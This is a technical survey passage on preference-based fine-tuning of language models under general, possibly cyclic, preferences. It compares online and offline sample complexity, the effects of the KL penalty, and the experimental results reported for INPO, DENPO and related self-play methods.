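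Tiapkin and colleagues prove convergence for policies with trainable parameters and sampled comparisons. Their self-play policy gradient method samples two responses from the current policy, obtains a comparison between them, and uses the result to update the parameters, with a correction for the KL penalty. Its gradients match those of Online IPO, an existing training method, apart from scaling and clipping.

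The theorem requires the policy to change smoothly with its parameters. It also requires the gradient to be large whenever the best-response gap is large, up to an approximation error, so that training can't stall at a bad policy. The paper verifies these conditions for tables of softmax probabilities and for a restricted class of parameterised policies, but not for the neural networks that developers train.

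Self-play also needs a sufficiently strong penalty in this analysis. Tiapkin and colleagues don't know whether this requirement reflects a real instability or a limit of the proof. In their simulated game, the gap for Online IPO and the other baselines rose and fell during training. They take this as evidence that the condition is necessary, although a gap that sometimes rises can still converge. The proximal-point version doesn't need the condition.

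Either version uses on the order of 1/ε² comparisons for a table with a single prompt and 1/ε⁴ for the wider class with many prompts. At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, 1/ε⁴ is 100 million, compared with 100 for the theorems that assume an equilibrium oracle. The method uses each comparison for one gradient and then discards it. If a fitted preference model replaces the annotators, the comparisons require only computation, and the bound on X accounts for the model's errors.

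A developer can also check the result of training without a convergence theorem. For a single prompt, the formula for the best response gives the gap of any policy π exactly:

Δ(π) = (log Z)/η − 1/2 + KL(π‖π₀)/η,

where Z is the average of exp(η·P(b beats π)) over responses b from π₀. For the earlier policy that almost always answers A, this gives the same gap of 0.187. The developer can estimate Z and the KL divergence by sampling from the two policies and using the fitted model for the win rates, with no search over opponents.

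With too few samples, the estimated gap tends to be too low. Suppose η = 10 and π₀ has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing one response that always beats π, while every other response beats π half the time. If the samples miss the strong response, the estimate is too low by about 0.014, so the check may need thousands of samples per prompt.

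## What can online interaction achieve that a fixed dataset cannot?

An online learner can collect comparisons that a fixed dataset lacks. For general preferences, one missing comparison can make the equilibrium impossible to learn, however many others the dataset contains. But the resulting loss is small when the KL penalty is strong, and data sampled from the reference policy would usually include the missing comparison.

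### One missing comparison

Suppose a prompt has three responses, A, B and C. A loses to B and to C with probability 0.9, and either B always beats C or C always beats B. The dataset compares A with B and A with C any number of times, but never B with C. A developer who compares every new answer with the same baseline answer gets data like this.

Without a penalty, the von Neumann winner always answers B if B beats C, and always answers C otherwise. Let the learner's policy give the three responses probabilities a, b and c. If B beats C, the policy wins only 0.1a + 0.5b of its comparisons against an opponent that always answers B, so its gap is at least 0.5 − 0.1a − 0.5b. If C beats B, the gap is at least 0.5 − 0.1a − 0.5c. The average of these two lower bounds is

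0.5 − 0.1a − 0.25(b + c) = 0.25 + 0.15a.

The data look the same in both cases, so the learner can't adapt its policy to the case it faces. Its gap is therefore at least 0.25 in one of them, however much data it has. An online learner can identify the case by having the judge compare B with C once.

Under Bradley-Terry, the missing comparison between B and C would not matter. Their rewards would both exceed A's by ln 9, so they would have to tie. Comparisons with a common baseline determine all the others when a reward exists, but under general preferences either B or C could be preferred to the other.

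*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) constructs two preference models for which the data cover a von Neumann winner with a coefficient of at most 2, and proves that no offline guarantee can depend on this coefficient alone. This holds even when the learner has a small class of candidate models that includes the true one. The proof needed a new construction because Cui and Du's games violate the sum rule.

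We now add a KL penalty and a uniform reference policy π₀. The two cases mirror each other and the gap is convex, so the learner's safest policy gives B and C equal probability. The table compares that policy's gap with the gap of π₀, which requires no data.

| η | Gap of π₀ | Smallest gap an offline learner can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.013 |
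| 0.1 | 0.0027 | 0.0010 |

At η = 1, the loss from the missing comparison is about a nineteenth of what it would be without a penalty. Much of this reduction occurs because a strong penalty leaves little to gain from any data. At η = 1, the offline learner can guarantee only about half of the possible improvement over π₀, while the online learner can achieve all of it.

### Why the difference narrows under strong regularisation

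If the developer samples both responses from the uniform π₀, on average two in nine pairs compare B with C. The chance that none of 20 such pairs compares B with C is below 1%. A fixed dataset therefore also solves this example, provided the right policy generates it.

The KL penalty extends this to other games, because it keeps every candidate equilibrium within a factor of e^η of π₀. The greedy online learner of Wu and colleagues also draws one response in each pair from π₀. The probability of any given pair in its data is therefore within a factor of e^η of its probability in a dataset sampled entirely from π₀. This factor is 1.65 at η = 0.5, so the two datasets contain much the same comparisons, but it is 148 at η = 5, so they can differ a lot.

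The proven guarantees don't favour interaction when η is small. With η = 1, 1,000 candidate models and δ = 0.05, the sum-rule argument guarantees a gap of 0.01 after about 120,000 comparisons sampled from π₀. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang) analyses the online algorithm of Wu and colleagues and guarantees the same gap for the current policy only after about 1.3 million rounds. The larger number reflects worst-case steps in the proof.

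Interaction also can't improve the dependence on ε. The earlier requirement of about η/ε comparisons for small ε comes from a problem with two responses, where only one pair is worth comparing, so it applies to both online and offline learners. But an online learner can reduce the coverage factor that multiplies this number.

### A separation when the penalty is weak

A two-response game shows how large that reduction can be. Let η = 20, and suppose π₀ gives an unusual answer r with probability 0.67% and a common answer A otherwise. The learner is given that r beats A with probability either 0.73 or 0.77, but not which. The equilibrium policy answers r about 40% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second. A learner that can't distinguish the two cases has a gap of at least about 0.001 in one of them.

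Telling them apart with 95% confidence takes about 1,300 comparisons of r with A. Only 1.3% of pairs from π₀ compare these two answers, so a dataset sampled from π₀ must contain about 95,000 pairs. The greedy online learner answers r 40% to 60% of the time from the start, and π₀ almost always supplies A as the other response, so the learner needs only 2,100 to 3,200 pairs.

For general η, giving r a probability of e^(−η/4) under π₀ produces the same situation. The offline learner then needs on the order of e^(η/4)·η/ε comparisons, while the online learner needs on the order of η/ε. An online learner that doesn't know in advance that r is strong would first have to sample from π₀ until r appeared often enough to show that it usually wins. The number of extra comparisons this takes depends on η but doesn't grow as ε shrinks. Poor coverage therefore adds to the number of comparisons needed online,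 but multiplies the number needed offline.

This argument covers a single simple game, which has only two responses and so can't contain a preference cycle. No published lower bound appears to separate the online and offline settings for the regularised preference game more generally.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves a separation of the same form for preferences that come from a reward. It assumes Bradley-Terry preferences and policies proportional to π₀(a)·exp(θ·φ(a)), where φ(a) is a known feature vector and θ is unknown. The error ε is the distance between the learned θ and the true one. R limits the size of θ, and C measures how badly a policy within distance R of the target can cover it, which is of order e^R in the worst case.

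Their online learner uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a policy to comparisons without training a separate reward model. In each round it samples a batch of pairs from its current policy, obtains the preferences and refits. If the batch is large enough, the new policy lies closer to the target and covers it better, so the next batch is more informative. Up to constants and logarithms, the totals are

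- offline, with data from π₀: at least C/ε²,
- online: the larger of R²/ε² and C·log(R/ε).

The paper's introduction gives only the term with C for the online learner, but the R²/ε² term can be larger. With R = 10, C = e¹⁰ and ε = 0.01, the offline learner needs about 220 million comparisons, while the online learner needs about a million, which come from the R²/ε² term. The best-response gap grows with the square of the distance in θ, so 1/ε² here corresponds to the fast rate of 1/gap.

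Under Bradley-Terry, the preference game with log-odds as payoffs splits into two copies of the reward problem, so the offline lower bound carries over exactly. With probabilities as payoffs, the target policy is different, so the bound's constants don't carry over. The online upper bound doesn't extend to general preferences, because its proof uses each comparison to learn about the rewards of all other responses.

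### Rare answers and data from other models

An online learner can also concentrate its comparisons on the answers that turn out to matter. Suppose π₀ occasionally produces one of 1,000 unusual answers. One of them beats the common answer A with probability 0.9, and the rest lose to it with probability 0.9. Estimating the strong answer's win rate with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 1,000 comparisons. A developer who must fix all the pairs in advance doesn't know which answer is strong, so they need 1,000 comparisons for each, or a million in total. An online learner can compare each answer with A ten times and keep those that win at least seven. Almost certainly only the strong answer remains, and the learner can then compare it with A 1,000 more times, for a total of about 11,000 comparisons.

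The learner still has to produce an answer before anyone can judge it. Kim and colleagues cite earlier lower bounds for reward-based learning in which even an online learner that starts from π₀ needs about as many samples as the target's coverage coefficient. The proofs use a good answer that π₀ is unlikely to produce even once. But generating answers is usually cheaper than labelling them. If π₀ produces an answer once in 22,000 samples, a developer can generate that many, remove the duplicates and pay annotators to compare only the distinct ones. The developer can do this before labelling starts, so a fixed dataset can benefit too.

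If a model other than π₀ wrote the recorded responses, one new batch of pairs from π₀ may be enough to fix the coverage. The benefit of further rounds then depends on the penalty. They can help little at η = 0.5, but potentially a great deal at η = 20.

### Combining old and new comparisons

Developers can usually combine old data with new. In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) mention Llama 2, which combined 1.5 million open-source comparisons with about 1.4 million new ones. They analyse offline, online and hybrid learning for a KL-regularised objective, assuming Bradley-Terry preferences and a reward that is linear in d known features.

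The offline algorithm is pessimistic, and its error depends on how well the data cover the difference in average features between the optimal policy and a reference policy. The online algorithm doesn't need this coverage. It chooses the policy for the second response to make the comparison uncertain, while limiting how far that policy is from the main one. For d features and a target error of ε, it uses about d²/(κ²ε²) comparisons, where κ is the smallest slope of the logistic function. With ten features, κ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, that is about 250,000 comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms.

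The hybrid algorithm starts from the old data and adds T batches of m comparisons. As in greedy sampling, the main policy is optimal for the fitted model and the second response comes from the reference policy. If the old and new datasets are about the same size, the best policy from any round has an error of order

d/(κ√m) + (√d/κ)·C/√(mT),

up to logarithms, where C describes how well the old data cover the optimal policy relative to the reference.

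This formula doesn't prove that new comparisons improve coverage, because its second term doesn't account for any such improvement. Xiong and colleagues argue informally that they do, because as the main policy approaches the optimum, the new pairs increasingly compare near-optimal responses with reference responses, which is the contrast the learner needs to estimate.

That argument depends on having a reward. In the A–B–C example, a dataset that compares B and C only with A covers the contrast between the best response and the baseline A in both cases, but it doesn't determine the equilibrium. New data wouldn't determine it either if the second response always came from a policy that answers A. For general preferences, the second response must sometimes be a serious rival to the first. A reference policy ensures this if it gives all the rivals a reasonable probability.

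Pooling old and new data does carry over to general preferences. Suppose the old dataset has n_old comparisons with a coverage coefficient of C for pairs from π₀, and the developer adds n_new pairs sampled from π₀. Maximum likelihood limits the total squared error over both parts, so the fitted model has the same guarantee as one trained on

n_new + n_old/C

comparisons from π₀. With C = 100, 1.5 million old comparisons are worth 15,000 new ones. If C is infinite, as in the A–B–C example, they add nothing to this guarantee, although they still determine how often A wins.

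Kim and colleagues describe a hybrid that needs only two rounds. Half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution of prompts and responses, chosen so that the features vary as much as possible in every direction. The method needs on the order of dR²/ε² comparisons, with no coverage coefficient, and the developer can collect the fixed half before training. But computing the fixed distribution requires a separate optimisation over responses for every prompt, which isn't practical for a language model, and the result again relies on a linear reward.

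### New responses without new labels

Interaction can also mean sampling new responses without asking annotators about them. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses "online" in this sense. The paper assumes that preferences come from a reward and compares DPO with standard RLHF. Standard RLHF fits a reward model to the same fixed comparisons that DPO uses, then trains the policy on its own new responses, scored by that model.

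DPO trains only on the recorded responses, so its penalty has no effect on responses outside the data. Suppose there are three responses, the reference policy can produce only two of them, and η = 10. If the rewards implied by the DPO policy are 0.01 too low for those two, the policy gives each of them e^(−0.1) times its optimal probability, which leaves 9.5% for the third. The policy fits the data almost perfectly, but its KL divergence from the reference is infinite.

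A language model gives every response a nonzero probability. If the reference gave the third response a probability of 10⁻⁴⁴⁷ instead of zero, the penalty would still be about 9.8, far more than rewards between 0 and 1 could offset. Song and colleagues prove that DPO and IPO can both fail in this way unless the reference policy covers every policy, a condition they call global coverage.

RLHF computes the KL penalty on the policy's own responses. If the fitted rewards lie between −R and R, the policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most 2ηR, so the data only need to cover policies within that distance. Song and colleagues conjecture that RLHF without pessimism needs data that cover more than the optimal policy, because a small KL divergence still allows very large probability ratios. Wu and colleagues later proved a guarantee without pessimism, but its factor of e^(2η) reflects the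 same difficulty.

For the preference game, the corresponding distinction is between fitting a policy directly to the comparisons and fitting a preference model, then solving the game it defines. The offline algorithms of Wu et al. and Zhang et al. take the second approach. With a language model, solving the game means sampling new responses, so these algorithms would count as online in Song et al.'s terminology. The win rates they use always lie between 0 and 1, so the scores are bounded without a further assumption.

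Song and colleagues also modify DPO by adding a penalty on freshly sampled responses, which requires no new labels. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, this raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49.

An experiment by Xiong and colleagues suggests how much new labels add beyond this. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model and used a larger reward model as the judge. Offline DPO used 77,000 comparisons and reached an average reward of 2.15. A hybrid learner with the same total, 25,000 old comparisons and 52,000 new ones collected over three rounds, reached 2.67. A third method repeatedly generated new responses but labelled them with a reward model fitted to the fixed data. It reached 2.59, achieving about 85% of the hybrid learner's improvement over DPO without further comparisons from the judge. Because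 the judge was a reward model, its preferences contained no cycles, so the experiment couldn't show the kind of loss that occurs in the A–B–C example.

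## Do experiments and practical settings bear the guarantees out?

In a simulation, the experimenter knows the true preferences and can calculate regret exactly. Experiments on language models instead report win rates against fixed opponents. The three such experiments described here train on the preference game, but none measures the best-response gap. The most recent also uses a penalty hundreds of times weaker than those for which the logarithmic guarantees are informative.

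### Simulated preferences

Wu and colleagues simulated online learning with six responses. Each prompt and each response is a vector of five random numbers between 0 and 1, and 125 more random numbers M determine the preferences:

s(a, b) = Σ x_i·M_ijk·a_j·b_k, and P(x, a, b) = s(a, b)/(s(a, b) + s(b, a)).

Wu and colleagues set η = 1 and averaged five runs. They found Ye and colleagues' enhancer, which should have been the optimistic baseline, too hard to compute. Their substitute samples one or three candidates from the learner's own policy and uses the best as the second response. Greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than this substitute, but regret grew at a similar rate for both. In further runs with η at 1, 2 and 3, greedy sampling converged each time.

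This is weak evidence, because the simulated judge picks either response with nearly equal probability. The scores s(a, b) and s(b, a) are both sums of 125 positive terms, so they are almost equal. Based on their variances, a typical preference probability is within 0.02 of 1/2. A learner that always played a uniform reference policy would have a gap of about 0.00005, or a regret of only 0.5 over 10,000 rounds, so most of the simulated regret probably comes from early estimates that are too extreme. The substitute baseline doesn't select for uncertain comparisons either, and it has only one candidate to choose from.

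The Bradley-Terry simulation in the same paper is more informative. Its rewards are xᵀWa for a random 5 × 5 matrix W, so the six responses' rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.8. The baseline is also properly optimistic, since it adds an uncertainty bonus to each estimated reward. Greedy sampling again had slightly higher regret than the baseline, and its regret grew at a similar rate. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger constant in greedy sampling's bound.

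These simulations stop at η = 3, so they don't test the larger values at which optimism began to outperform greedy sampling in the reward-based simulation by Wang, Hong and Wang.

### Language models trained on the game

Ye and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the theory. They started from Zephyr-7B-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, and used a preference model based on Llama 3 8B as the true judge. In each of three rounds, the learner fitted its own preference model to all the labels so far, then trained a policy from the starting model with self-play IPO, a loss whose minimiser is the equilibrium of the fitted game. The second response in each pair was the winner of a tournament among four samples. This enhancer selects strong answers, whereas the enhancer in Ye and colleagues' theoretical algorithm looks for uncertain comparisons.

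On 3,000 held-out prompts, the same judge preferred the online policy to an offline IPO policy 78% of the time. Offline DPO won 41% of its comparisons with offline IPO, and the starting model won 12%. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with its own, the online policy won 17.7% of comparisons, offline IPO and offline DPO each won about 9.4%, and the starting model won 4.6%.

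The offline methods used one comparison for each of 60,000 prompts. The online method runs a tournament among four responses, which needs several comparisons per prompt, and Ye and colleagues don't state the total. Unlike the offline methods, it also fits a preference model and trains on fresh responses. The 78% therefore shows that the whole procedure works better, but not how much of the improvement comes from choosing better comparisons.

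*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* reports a larger test of INPO, the self-play method that in theory needs one comparison per pair. Training ran for three rounds, starting from a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, with either a Bradley-Terry reward model or a pairwise preference model as the judge. The baselines were iterative DPO, which refits a reward-based loss in each round, and SPPO, a self-play method that estimates each response's win rate. The AlpacaEval scores here are adjusted for its judge's bias toward long answers. Arena-Hard compares answers to 500 technical questions with those of an early GPT-4.

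| Method | Judge in training | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | 16.0 | 10.2 |
| Iterative DPO | Reward model | 28.3 | 24.2 |
| Iterative DPO | Preference model | 28.5 | 29.6 |
| SPPO | Preference model | 32.8 | 29.2 |
| INPO | Reward model | 37.6 | 34.7 |
| INPO | Preference model | 42.6 | 37.8 |

These scores date from 2024, and only the differences between them still matter. With the reward model as judge, preferences contain no cycles, yet INPO beats iterative DPO by 9.3 points on AlpacaEval 2. Switching INPO to the preference model adds 5.0 points. Most of INPO's advantage therefore doesn't depend on general preferences. The other 5.0 points could come from cycles or from a more accurate judge.

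The training also raised scores on several academic tests. The average over six tests rose from 55.5 to 60.0, although the score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 30.2 to 28.9.

### Does deliberate exploration help a language model?

The third experiment is in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026). Its practical method, DENPO, modifies INPO by adding a term that rewards the new policy for giving high probability to the previous policy's responses, which stabilises training. It also trains a second model, the explorer, to supply one response in each pair.

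They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and ran three rounds of 20,000 prompts each, with a reward model as judge. They compared DENPO with INPO and with XPO, an exploratory version of DPO for Bradley-Terry preferences. The table gives averages over three training runs. Nan and colleagues varied both η and α, the learning rate of the self-play update.

| η | α | AlpacaEval 2, INPO (%) | AlpacaEval 2, DENPO (%) | Arena-Hard, INPO (%) | Arena-Hard, DENPO (%) |
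|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 133 | 45.8 | 44.3 | 50.8 | 50.7 |
| 400 | 267 | 44.2 | 45.5 | 48.6 | 53.1 |
| 800 | 533 | 39.6 | 47.5 | 38.7 | 51.4 |
| 1,600 | 1,067 | 26.8 | 47.9 | 17.7 | 55.1 |

The starting model scored 28.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and 36.4% on Arena-Hard, and XPO scored 40.8% and 45.3%. DENPO was no better than INPO at the smallest learning rate, but at the largest it reached its best scores while INPO fell below the starting model. With each method at its best setting, DENPO led by 2.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.3 on Arena-Hard.

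The experiment by Nan and colleagues supports the claim that explicit exploration and the stabilising term together let training take larger steps. They conclude that exploration is useful in practice, but DENPO always includes both changes, and the stabilising term alone could explain why it still works at a high learning rate. INPO did best at the smallest learning rate in the search, so an even smaller one might have narrowed the gap between the two methods.

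The explorer also differs from the one in the theory, which looks for the policies the data leave most uncertain. The practical explorer favours responses whose probability rose most in the latest update, whether or not the learner is uncertain about them, so it pushes further in the direction training is already taking.

### What the win rates reveal about the gap

A head-to-head win rate gives a lower bound on the losing policy's gap. If π′ beats π with probability w, π's gap is at least w − 1/2, adjusted for the difference between the two penalties.

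If we ignore the penalties, the 78% that Ye and colleagues report implies a gap of at least 0.28 for offline IPO. The starting model loses to offline IPO 88% of the time, so its gap is at least 0.38. The published comparisons include no stronger opponent for the online policy, so they give no such bound for it, and it could be close to the equilibrium or far from it.

An opponent that picks the best of 64 samples from the reference policy π₀ would be a better test. Its KL divergence from π₀ is at most log 64 − 63/64, or about 3.2. At η = 400 the resulting penalty is less than 0.01, so almost all of the opponent's advantage in win rate counts towards the gap. The test becomes useless at η = 1, because the penalty can be as large as 3.2, which is more than any win rate could offset.

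The scores also don't show how fast the gap shrinks with more comparisons. Nan and colleagues report results by the number of preference queries, counting ten per prompt for INPO and eight for DENPO. Between 320,000 and 480,000 queries, DENPO's best version rose from 46.9% to 47.9% on AlpacaEval 2. Between 400,000 and 600,000, INPO rose from 45.2% to 45.8% on AlpacaEval 2 but fell from 52.4% to 50.8% on Arena-Hard. A gap proportional to 1/n would shrink by a third over either interval, and one proportional to 1/√n by 18%. Nobody knows what the equilibrium policy would score, so these figures are consistent with both rates.

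More comparisons can make the policy worse. In one run, Nan and colleagues continued INPO for six rounds, or 1.2 million queries. Its AlpacaEval 2 score fell to 37.8% and its Arena-Hard score fell to 33.8%, below the starting model's 36.4%. The theorems don't rule this out, because they assume an exact equilibrium solver or exact updates, and the evaluation uses a different judge from training.

### The penalties that developers use

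These experiments use a very wide range of η values. The last column gives e^(2η), the earlier limit on the coverage factor for data from π₀.

| Experiment | Penalty coefficient, 1/η | η | e^(2η) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, simulations | 0.33 to 1 | 1 to 3 | 7 to 400 |
| Ye and colleagues, offline IPO | 0.1, 0.5 and 1 | 10, 2 and 1 | 485 million, 55 and 7 |
| Nan and colleagues | 0.000625 to 0.0025 | 400 to 1,600 | 10³⁴⁷ to 10¹³⁹⁰ |

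Ye and colleagues chose a coefficient of 0.1 because the IPO policy with that coefficient beat the starting model most often: 88% of the time, compared with 80% for a coefficient of 0.5 and 71% for 1. It was also the weakest penalty they tried. They judged the policies by win rate alone, which favours weak penalties.

The KL penalty was even weaker than their η of 10 implies, because they divided each response's log-probability by its length. Without this, training failed to converge. For two responses of 200 tokens, the resulting loss has the same minimiser as ordinary IPO with η 200 times larger, or 2,000. When the responses differ in length, no single KL penalty gives the same solution.

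At η = 400, the exponential guarantees for greedy sampling are too weak to be useful in practice. The best online bound that doesn't involve the eluder dimension contains e^(3η), which is about 10⁵²¹. A few rounds of training don't reach the equilibrium, so the trained policy stays closer to π₀ than η = 400 allows. But even at η = 25, the smallest value that allows the probability ratio of e²⁵ mentioned earlier, e^(3η) is about 10³².

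Nan and colleagues prove that INPO can fail in this way. For some preference game, with n samples per round for T rounds, INPO's gap stays above a fixed constant in every round with probability at least 1 − δ whenever

4n(T + 1) ≤ δ·e^(η/4).

The paper's text gives the required number of samples as e^η, but the proposition proves only e^(η/4). With three rounds and δ = 0.05, the condition fails at η = 10 even with one sample per round. It holds for up to 225 million samples per round at η = 100, and for up to about 10⁴¹ at η = 400.

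INPO nevertheless improved on the starting model by 17 points at η = 400. The lower bound describes a game in which success depends on answers that π₀ almost never gives. The experiment suggests that a capable chat model often produces answers better than its typical one, so training can improve it without finding such rare answers. If the learner and its rivals may only pick the best of K samples from π₀, no answer becomes more than K times as likely. The coverage factor is then at most K², or 64 for K = 8, whatever η is. This restricted game is closer to what the experiments test, but a policy that does well in it may still lose to a rival that is not restricted in this way.

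A theorem without the exponential factor can also be impractical. ENPO, the theoretical version of DENPO, has regret of order √T that depends only polynomially on η, and it requires neither an equilibrium oracle nor a fitted preference model. With the published constants and η = 400, the regret bound falls below 0.1 per round only after more than 10²⁰ rounds, and the number of comparisons in round t grows like t³.

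A second algorithm, BENPO, does better by using an equilibrium oracle. It is essentially the GP-UCB method of Wang, Hong and Wang, and is just as hard to run on a language model. At η = 400 and δ = 0.05, its logarithmic bound guarantees an average duality gap of 0.1 only after about 50 million comparisons, even with two candidate models.

Weak penalties also remove most of the benefit of the faster rate, which applies only to gaps well below 1/η. The value of 1/η is 0.0025 at η = 400 and about 0.0006 at η = 1,600.

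In *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, setting the penalty to zero lowered INPO's scores by only 1.0 to 2.2 points. Differences of this size could be partly chance, since Nan and colleagues found standard deviations of 0.5 to 1.8 points across repeated INPO runs on AlpacaEval 2, and larger ones on Arena-Hard.

### When the model class omits the truth

All the learning guarantees except ENPO's assume realisability. ENPO's instead requires the policy class to contain the exact result of the next self-play update for every policy in the class that isn't already near the equilibrium. Nobody can check either condition for a neural network.

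The squared-error bound X ≤ 4η·s² holds even when realisability fails and every candidate model is wrong, because its proof needs only a fitted model that obeys the sum rule. Realisability is needed later, to ensure that the error s² shrinks as data accumulate. If even the best candidate has a root-mean-square error of m, the guarantee levels off at about 4η·C·m², where C is the coverage factor. The linear bound levels off at about √C·m. With m = 0.05 and C = 1, the smaller of the two is 0.01 at η = 1 and 0.05 for any η above 5, so a strong penalty (small η) also limits the harm from a wrong model.

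Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to cyclic preferences is the most important case. Suppose a developer does this for the earlier cycle, with win probabilities of 0.9 and a reference policy of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), using unlimited comparisons from π₀, and then computes the equilibrium of the fitted game. The fitted probabilities are 0.78 for A against B, 0.19 for B against C and 0.54 for C against A. The true gaps are as follows.

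| η | Gap of π₀ | Gap after fitting Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008 | 0.0002 |
| 3 | 0.023 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 0.054 | 0.113 |

At η = 1, the wrong model achieves 97% of the possible improvement. A maximum-likelihood fit with a separate reward for each response reproduces every response's win rate against π₀ exactly, even when its individual probabilities are wrong. With a strong penalty, all the relevant opponents resemble π₀, so these win rates nearly determine the equilibrium.

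At η = 10, the developer would have done better not to train. The learned policy answers A 77% of the time because, in the fitted model, C beats A only slightly more than half the time. The strongest opponent answers C 86% of the time and wins most comparisons.

Weaker cycles need a larger η to have the same relative effect, and the absolute loss is smaller. With probabilities of 0.6 instead of 0.9, the fitted policy at η = 40 has a gap of about 0.03, again roughly twice that of π₀. At η = 400, a cycle with probabilities of 0.51 would have the same relative effect, but the loss would be only about 0.003. Whether the general model is worth using therefore depends on both the strength of the cycles and the penalty.

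Cycles also make the general model harder to use at these settings. With exact updates at η = 400 and α = 133, self-play near a uniform equilibrium spirals away if the cycle's probabilities exceed about 0.51. Nan and colleagues' experiment didn't test this, because its labels came from a reward model and contained no cycles.

### How common are intransitive preferences?

None of these experiments counts preference cycles. Ye and colleagues and *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* both cite psychological studies of intransitive choice from 1954 and 1969, but those studies don't show how common such cycles are when people compare chatbot answers.

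In INPO's training procedure, the last of the eleven comparisons in each tournament is between the supposed best response and the supposed worst, and the method discards the pair if the worst wins. A transitive judge that makes no random errors would never choose the worst, so the share of discarded pairs gives some evidence of how inconsistent the preference model is. INPO's main results don't include this share.

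Counting cycles would exaggerate the problem. If a judge finds three answers equally good and picks at random, the three comparisons form a cycle a quarter of the time, although Bradley-Terry holds exactly. A better test adds the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A, which must total zero under Bradley-Terry. If each of these preferences has probability 0.6, the total is about 1.2. Detecting that difference takes about 33 comparisons of each pair, or 100 per triple. For a model judge that outputs probabilities, three queries are enough, unless the order in which it reads the answers affects its output.

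The order in which the judge sees two answers can affect its choice, and then it violates even the sum rule, which requires the two answers' win probabilities to add to 1. Ye and colleagues note that a preference model may favour whichever answer comes first, and they shuffle the order when training theirs. Some of their reported win rates still don't sum to 100%. The starting model wins 23.1% against one IPO policy and loses 71.0%, a total of 94.1%, which could reflect ties, order effects or a misprint. Randomising the order at every query restores the sum rule, because the probability that an answer wins is then the average over the two orders. It doesn't remove cycles, and if the order effect varies from pair to pair, the averaged preferences can contain cycles caused by the presentation order rather than the answers.
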